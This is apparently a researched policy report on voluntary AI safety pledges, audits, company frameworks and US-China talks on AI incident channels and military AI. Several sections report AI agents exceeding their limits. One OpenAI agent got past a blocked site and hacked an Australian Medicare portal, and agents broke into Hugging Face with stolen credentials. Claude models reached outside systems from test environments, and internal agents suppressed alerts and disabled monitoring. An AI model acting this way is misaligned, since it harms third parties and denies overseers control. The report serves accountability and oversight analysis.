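Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to follow up the Accord. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the US securities regulator. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found that nothing the government had released gave the group a role in enforcing the pledge. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group has to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

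The Accord originally had no dates. The task force met the companies on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
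| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to test, since outsiders can ask on 1 January whether each company has an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start with nothing to audit against, because the companies need not have minimum standards until a month after the hiring deadline. The promise about the board is weaker still. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that companies "will aim" to have the committee meet.

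The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and they stressed the need for auditing standards, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report on the same meeting. Common standards would let outsiders compare audits. But competitors that agree on how to restrain themselves run a legal risk, and Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

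OpenAI acted on the third layer in November, before the December meeting, by signing agreements with four outside groups. It said this work supported its commitments under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each group will do. Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some unreleased, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish its findings.

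OpenAI is offering access to source code, training data and unfinished models, far more than outside testers need to check a finished product. The work by Apollo and METR is also close to the auditing the Accord calls for, while Goodfire's is more like consulting. OpenAI chose all four groups, and it has promised reports but has not committed to acting on them.

Unsettled funding and staff fear can also weaken audits. The evaluators are mostly non-profits, and nobody has settled who should pay them, as the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian complained in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), apparently a reprint of a CNBC report. The article also covers OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in the autumn of 2026. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One wrote that former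 colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but auditors depend heavily on staff to point out where to look, so even a mistaken fear of talking would make audits worse.

Auditing AI systems is also getting harder. The systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them, according to *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026). Accountants can apply rules refined over decades, but AI auditors in 2027 will have to develop some of their own tests.

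### What the scorecards measure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies that made them on what they had disclosed. The average score was a little above half the available marks, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

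Wang and colleagues scored public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights. The scores do show that outsiders could not tell whether 11 companies had kept this promise. More scoring cannot solve this problem because too little evidence is published, but an auditor who inspects a company and publishes only a verdict might solve it.

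On 10 February 2025, the Seoul deadline, a public scorecard was published with a grade for each company's framework. Its maker judged both compliance and quality to be much worse than hoped. Companies seemed to differ mainly in how vague their frameworks were, rather than competing to be safest. The maker described the grades as one person's opinion, and they mostly concerned what companies had written. The students who graded climate pledges before anyone had contributed were also judging promises rather than actions.

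Ten months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published frameworks. All 12 are among the 20 Seoul signatories, so by this count the other eight had still not published one. METR also recorded which elements each framework contained.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
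| Protection of model weights | 11 of 12 | Naver |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 of 12 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Stated timing of tests | 9 of 12 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Some form of accountability | 12 of 12 | None |

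The core of the Seoul promise was to set thresholds and to hold back both development and deployment of any model a company could not keep within them. By METR's count, six companies have all three elements in their frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. They make up 30% of the signatories but include most of the leading Western developers. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023 and works with some of the companies, so it has an interest in the frameworks' success, but anyone can check its counts against the documents.

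Safety frameworks that share an element can still set very different requirements. For biological weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold if it gives a novice enough help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. Microsoft rates the risk as low if a model only repeats public information. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's, keeps the threshold in place, while a company that compared its model with whatever else was on the market could find each new model only slightly more dangerous than the last.

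The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on the American school scale, using 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, got grades in the D range. No company got more than a D for planning for the existential risks of the very powerful systems that several of them say they intend to build.

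OpenAI's 83% and its C+ measure different things. Wang and colleagues assessed whether a company had disclosed doing what it promised, while the Index panel judged whether its practices are good enough. A company can fully keep an undemanding promise and still get a low Index grade, so a low grade is not evidence of a broken pledge.

### Publishing a policy and following it

Both kinds of score depend mostly on documents, and a company can publish an excellent framework and then ignore it. The clearest evidence of how companies behave comes from individual cases where a policy required something on a particular date.

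Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety information only some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise of transparency. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. The promise left room for dispute because it did not specify when a company must publish, and Google could call a publicly available version "experimental".

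xAI published a draft framework on the Seoul deadline and promised a revised one within three months. It missed that date too, and released a final version in August 2025, after launching a new flagship model in July. This breach was unusually easy to see because xAI had given itself a deadline. It doesn't seem to have cost the company much.

There are cases on the other side. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to someone with basic training who wanted to make a biological weapon, so it applied the stricter safeguards that its policy prescribes for such a model. About a week earlier, though, Anthropic had revised the policy so that the security safeguards no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. More recently, ITPro reported that OpenAI would not release its next Astra model because it did not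 stay within the scope of its tasks. Holding back a finished model means giving up revenue, so this is better evidence than any framework. But the public learned about the problem only because OpenAI chose to mention it, and a company that quietly released such a model would look no worse on a scorecard.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can also stay in compliance with a pledge by revising it. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The same revision removed persuasion from the risks tracked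 under the framework.

Other companies have attached similar conditions to their pledges. Google DeepMind warned in early 2025 that its adoption of some protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta promised to protect its models against theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a clause much like OpenAI's, and also required the company to push the US government for regulation if it used the clause.

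In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise, made in 2023, to pause training on its own if its safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability. The third version of its safety policy separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In exchange for the dropped promise, it adds a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors kept going would help nobody.

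The companies' argument has some force. If a careless rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a careful company that withholds its own model prevents little harm. It loses customers, and with them money and influence it could have used for safety, while the least careful developer sets the pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which an unconditional promise to hold back is not credible. An honest conditional promise may be worth more than an absolute one that the company will drop under pressure. The honest developers in Han and colleagues' simulated race made conditional promises of this kind.

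Critics reply that the companies have kept the condition but left out the punishment for those who promised and cheated, which made the condition work in the simulation. Each company decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable", usually without having seen them. The Seoul text also contains no exemption for a rival's bad conduct. One critic said that Meta, by committing to act only where it is commercially practicable, has promised to do what suits it.

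The clauses also interact. Suppose four developers have safeguards of strength 8, 7, 6 and 2 on an invented scale, and each of the first three may lower its safeguards to one point above the weakest. All three can then go down to 3, although none of them wanted to and the fourth has signed nothing. OpenAI's test of overall risk is meant to prevent this. But each company can pass such a test separately, because its own reduction adds little risk once the weakest model is available. The three reductions together may still add a lot.

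OpenAI's duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly is therefore the most useful part of its clause, because competitors and officials would at least know that the standard had fallen and could respond. A company that lowers its safeguards by issuing a new version of its framework also does so in public, but readers have to compare the versions line by line to notice.

Anthropic's later conduct fits its argument that restraint has to be collective. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the evaluators, but neither man promised to slow down alone.

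### The 2026 agent incidents

Reporting accidents should be one of the easiest promises to keep. The summer of 2026 tested it, after AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had entered other organisations' systems without permission. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running programs and using websites.)

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. OpenAI's agent had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other parties' systems.

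An Australian case gives a much fuller record of how reporting worked, because the government had to table almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending when a health agency's site blocked its access to non-public data. The agent then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed. The dates below are in Australian time.

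| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
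| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

The delay had two parts. For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know about the breach. It found the breach only when it searched billions of past test and training runs for misbehaviour, and better monitoring of the kind in the Accord's first layer would have shortened this part. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before it told the victim, a gap it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, but the portal's flaw remained open in the meantime, and OpenAI could have sent a short early warning and a fuller report later.

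OpenAI also sent the message to the wrong place, an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and the agency did not notice it for about 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable. The government shares some of the blame. Its own systems failed to detect the breach, which Albanese said the investigation would cover, and the news then took nine days to reach his office. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

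It is hard to say that OpenAI broke a promise here, which is a weakness of the promises. In 2023 it pledged to share information on risks with governments. The Hiroshima code, in which it takes part, encourages companies to report incidents. Neither text specifies how soon a company must report, to whom, or whether it must tell the victim first. The Accord, signed five days after the news broke, contains a passage on models that hack into systems but sets no time limit for telling anyone outside the company. US state laws have begun to require incident reports.

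California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and sued the company on 16 November. He argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from these practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". No court has yet ruled on his claims.

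OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and listed the technical and independent reports it had published since July. This objection has some merit, because much of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from OpenAI itself. In October it disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta cites that disclosure against it. A rival that never searched its old test runs would have nothing to disclose and would look safer. If an incident harms a company equally whether the company or a journalist reports it, the company has less reason to look for incidents.

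Bonta's allegations, however, concern how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about them, and reporting an accident does not free a company of responsibility for it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office also says that nobody knows the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions. OpenAI could decide how much to publish and when under its voluntary commitments, but ignoring a subpoena can lead to a court order.

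## Narrow agreements between rival powers: incident channels and military AI

Australia is an American ally, and its government had no reason to think that OpenAI's agent had broken into the Medicare portal on orders from Washington. China's government might well suspect such orders if an American agent were found in a Chinese power grid. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. An incident channel is a set of agreed rules for giving that assurance.

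### How an incident channel works

The usual model for an AI incident channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, describes the present American and Russian centres as a secure 24-hour link for messages about arms control agreements. One of these, a binding agreement from 1988, requires each country to announce every launch of a long-range ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. Officials therefore do not have to decide under pressure what to report, whom to tell or what to include. An AI channel would need equally clear rules and a way to show that an event was not an attack.

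An AI incident is harder to define than a missile launch. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in the same Straits Times article, asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, gives three examples: an autonomous system malfunctions, criminals or other private groups steal and spread a frontier model's weights, or a compromised AI system attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. A definition works best if it describes what happened, because the victim can see the damage but not the motive.

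The people at each end of an incident channel must understand technical messages and have enough authority to act on them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution that combines the capacity to test models with authority over national security. Each would therefore have to link at least two offices. The two countries already have a leaders' hotline and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries, but according to the provisional recommendations, these lack sufficient speed, expertise, protocols and resilience.

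Private companies run frontier AI, which further complicates incident channels. Al-Sayed points out that the nuclear centres worked because the government sending a message also controlled the weapons it described. The American government learned of some recent AI intrusions only when the companies reported them. A government cannot warn another about an incident it does not know about, so a channel needs a domestic rule that makes companies report to their own government within hours.

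Deadlines for explaining an incident have to allow for a government not knowing at first what happened. American and Chinese security experts warn in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* that a government might have only minutes to judge whether its rival had attacked, which is too little time to investigate an intrusion. A workable rule could require a short reply within an hour, saying that the event was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A fuller report, due within a day or so, would give the victim what it needs to protect itself, such as the addresses the AI agent used and the systems it touched.

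### What a message can prove

A government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. A message is good evidence of an accident only if an attacker would be less willing to send it than an honest government would. For example, the sender could reveal the stolen password and the software flaw that its agent used. After an accident, the sender would lose little by revealing them, but an attacker would lose its access to the victim's systems. The sender can also announce the minute when it will stop the agent, so the victim can check whether the intrusion ends then.

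The invented figures below assume that, before any message, China thinks there is a 50% chance that an intrusion is a deliberate American attack.

| Kind of message | Chance the US sends it after an accident | Chance the US sends it during an attack | China's estimate of an attack after the message | China's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Reveals the way in | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

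A bare denial does not change China's estimate of the likelihood that the sender is guilty, while a message that reveals how the intruder got in cuts it from 50% to 20%. But once honest governments usually send such messages, silence suggests guilt, and a channel that nobody answers could be worse than having no channel. This nearly happened in 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart over the existing Defense Telephone Link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

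The incident channel requires little trust and no inspectors because the receiver can check each message against the traces in its own network. Hiding an accident would also give a government no lasting lead, whereas hiding a training run might. A government could still withhold information, since an intelligence agency may want to keep a software flaw for its own use.

### An agent in a power grid

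Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased agent late on a Saturday. The agent gets onto the internet and enters a Chinese electricity company's network to look for computing power. Nobody at the American company notices.

| Time after entry | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | The Chinese company sees an intrusion from an American data centre, and its automatic defences probe the source | The same happens, but China's centre also sends the address and asks what the US knows |
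| 90 minutes | The data centre reports a Chinese attack to Washington | The American centre replies "under investigation" and asks the data centre which customer is using that address |
| 4 hours | Chinese officials call the embassy, where nobody has heard of the test, and both militaries put their cyber units on alert | The developer finds the agent, and the American centre announces when it will stop |
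| 1 day | Each government has evidence of an attack by the other | The American centre sends the flaw and password the agent used, and China blocks them |

In this example, the exchange starts with a question from China. A rule that only required the responsible country to report would not have helped, because the American company didn't know what its agent was doing. A right to ask, with a deadline for the answer, is therefore at least as useful as a duty to report. Neither would help if both sides missed the intrusion, as they did at first in Australia. The American reply also depends on two private companies answering the phone on a Saturday night.

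Such a mistake could be serious because civilian networks can share equipment with military command systems, and Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of the experts in the Jerusalem Post article, also worries that one country's automatic defences could react to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate.

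### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2023 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, and they met in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call that meeting a mismatch. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

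In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant advance in talks whose results had been modest. The United States had adopted the same policy in 2022, and Britain and France followed later that year. American officials then spent a couple of years seeking a similar statement from China, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

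The 2024 statement was therefore shallow, at least for the Americans, who were restating existing policy. MacCarthy and Schonander add that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, so the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend this approach as a model, because a government has no reason to break a promise to do what it would have done anyway.

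The statement also left out other uses of AI in nuclear strategy. Chinese military researchers fear that American AI could find and help destroy China's nuclear missiles, according to *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian summary of a New York Times investigation based on more than 100 Chinese studies. An American president could keep full control of the decision to launch and still use AI to choose targets. No official talks on AI in nuclear weapons followed the 2024 statement.

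Official talks on AI in general lapsed as well. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on the subject. Unofficial meetings between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua continued, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes this to mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

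President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart an official dialogue. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty.

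The presidents accepted the idea in Washington later that week. A White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's foreign ministry published almost the same wording. It also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

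Those announcements left open what counts as an incident, who answers and how quickly. In mid-November, VOA reported that the two countries were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials. Relying on such contact is faster than building an institution, but it depends on a few people being available and on good terms.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Unlike the first statement, the second would allow an army to let AI decide on minor actions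 by itself.

The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's report named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The White House had not published its own account by 20 November, when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* compared the two sides.

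The accounts are compatible, since human control of AI in general could include Bessent's promise. But under them, each government could hold the other to different things. If the United States accused China of launching an autonomous attack, it could quote an American interview but only a broad sentence from China.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Trump had repeated to the other APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

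| Date | Subject | Where it is written down | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts of the Biden–Xi meeting | No official talks followed |
| Sept 2026 | AI dialogue | Statements by both governments | Next exchange was due in November |
| Sept 2026 | AI incident channel | Statements by both governments | Not operating in mid-November; no opening reported since |
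| Sept 2026 | Memorandum on military crisis communications | Chinese foreign ministry statement | Agreed in principle |
| Nov 2026 | Human part in military decisions | Bessent's interview; general wording from China | No joint text published |

It is also unclear how much a person must do. Centrum.cz asks whether one approval would cover a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm every strike. Before the September summit, Jiang had proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

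Human involvement can also fail to prevent a mistake. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on CNN reporting. People were involved throughout, so the operation would have met Bessent's standard. An incident channel might not have helped either, because the military could not have reported the error before noticing it.

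Trump said in early December that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). At that meeting, the presidents could agree on a text on AI, but they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

### Earlier promises between rivals

Rivals have kept some unenforced promises about weapons and spying, and three cases help explain when.

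Guzman and Meyer describe how the United States and the Soviet Union reciprocally observed the unratified SALT II treaty. Compliance was easy to check because satellites allowed each side to count the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers. In 1985 Reagan ordered the navy to dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not put the United States over a limit. Observance continued past December 1985, when the treaty would have expired if ratified. In May 1986 Reagan, citing Soviet violations, announced that the United States would no longer be bound, and that November it exceeded a limit by fitting one more bomber with cruise missiles.

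The reductions of 1991 were larger and faster. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its short-range, ground-launched nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons (meant for use on or near a battlefield) from its surface ships. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The main treaty on long-range weapons, by contrast, had taken nine years to negotiate. Neither side inspected the other. The United States brought its weapons home within a year and destroyed the last of the artillery warheads in 2003. Russia also made large cuts, but American officials later complained that it had not finished them.

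By 1991, the weapons had lost much of their military purpose, and the Soviet Union was breaking up, so a warhead could have fallen into the wrong hands. Both governments mostly promised what they already wanted to do, as in the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions. Without inspections, the United States could not later tell how many Russian warheads remained.

The 2015 promise on cyber theft is the closest precedent for AI. Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. The security firm FireEye, which had been tracking 72 groups it suspected of working from China, counted more than 60 intrusions by them in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016.

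This decline is weak evidence that the promise worked. FireEye dated its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and pointed to other causes, including a reorganisation of the Chinese military and American criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. A security firm also counts only the intrusions it detects, so hackers who became stealthier would have appeared to stop. By November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency had said publicly that China was breaking the agreement.

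The wording also made breaches hard to prove. The agreement banned theft meant to help companies but not spying for national security, so whether an intrusion broke it could depend on what the thief's government did with the files.

| Promise | What the other side could observe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II limits, 1980s | Missile silos, submarines and bombers, by satellite | Largely kept for several years, then abandoned |
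| Nuclear reductions, 1991 | Some withdrawals, but not destruction of warheads | Kept by the US, partly by Russia |
| Commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Some intrusions, but not their purpose | Fewer detected intrusions at first, then American accusations |

Satellites cannot show whether an officer studied a machine's advice or approved it without review. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions will therefore hold mainly for as long as each government wants human control for its own sake. If autonomous weapons begin to win battles because they react faster, governments will have less desire for human control, and the other side would struggle to notice the change.

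### Declarations on military AI

Larger groups have also tried to write principles for military AI. In February 2023 the United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Endorsing governments agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that governments should test systems throughout their lives, and that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments began to endorse that November omitted this provision.

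A separate series of summits on responsible military AI started in The Hague in the same month. Support for its texts has fallen.

| Text | States endorsing | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US-led declaration, November 2023 version | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña principles, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

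More than 80 states took part in the meeting in A Coruña, Spain. According to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, the principles concerned human accountability for AI weapons, clear chains of command and, where possible, openness about oversight. France, Germany, Britain and Ukraine endorsed them, but the United States and China did not. Officials said a government that limits itself could fall behind rivals that do not. Yet nine months later Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to something close to the principle of human accountability. The two presidents may prefer promises they make only to each other, or they may have wanted good news from a summit.

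Negotiators in Geneva took up the narrower subject of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

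Postponing the question of legal force let the talks begin, and drafters may write more precise rules if their governments have not yet accepted an obligation. But reluctant governments may weaken the text in case it becomes binding. The talks take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block the result. Willing states could then write a treaty elsewhere, as happened with landmines, but the states whose armies are building most of the weapons would probably not join.

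### Chip controls in the same week

On Monday 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries' data centres. CNA reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect that Thursday, while the presidents were meeting, but the Chinese account of the meeting still promised more cooperation on AI.

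Keeping chips out of the safety talks therefore worked that week. American negotiators had excluded export controls in September, although Beijing has wanted to reopen them more consistently than any other issue. MacCarthy and Schonander support the exclusion, and note that even officials who want much tighter controls favour safety talks. They also warn against using the talks to hold back Chinese models, because China would then see safety as another way to restrict its technology.

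Past disputes have spread to unrelated talks, however. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues as well as climate talks, according to ChinaTalk. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks has probably narrowed since a scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China. An incident channel needs a stable point of contact, but she thinks Beijing sees a fight inside the American government and doesn't know whom to talk to.

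More disputes between the United States and China are coming. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, shortly after a new Congress takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls, according to the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie* reports that on 30 November the US government warned American companies of growing legal risks in China, including prosecution and seizure of assets.

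Such disputes threaten some agreements more than others. The 2024 statement can survive a breakdown in talks because each government can keep a person in charge of its nuclear weapons without meeting the other. A dialogue on testing methods depends on meetings, which either side can cancel. An incident channel is less vulnerable than a dialogue but more vulnerable than the statement, since officials can keep answering messages during a quarrel if they already have offices, forms and habits for doing so. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said that it would still announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement. That routine was 35 years old by then, whereas the American and Chinese governments have not yet started one for AI.

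## Shared testing and technical standards

Governments that trust one another more than Washington and Beijing do have already started routinely having their experts test the same AI models together. This can bring national policies closer without a treaty. Several institutes choose a test, run it on one model and compare the scores. If the scores differ, they look for the cause and agree on a method. Each government then decides for itself what to do about the model, but they all have comparable evidence. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes that tests have helped governments reach cooperation agreements by giving officials a shared language.

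Agreeing on a testing method is mostly a coordination problem, so institutes have a reason to use the common one even without enforcement. But governments that agree on a measurement can still disagree on policy. For example, two governments might both find that a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and one might block its release while the other allows it.

### The network of institutes

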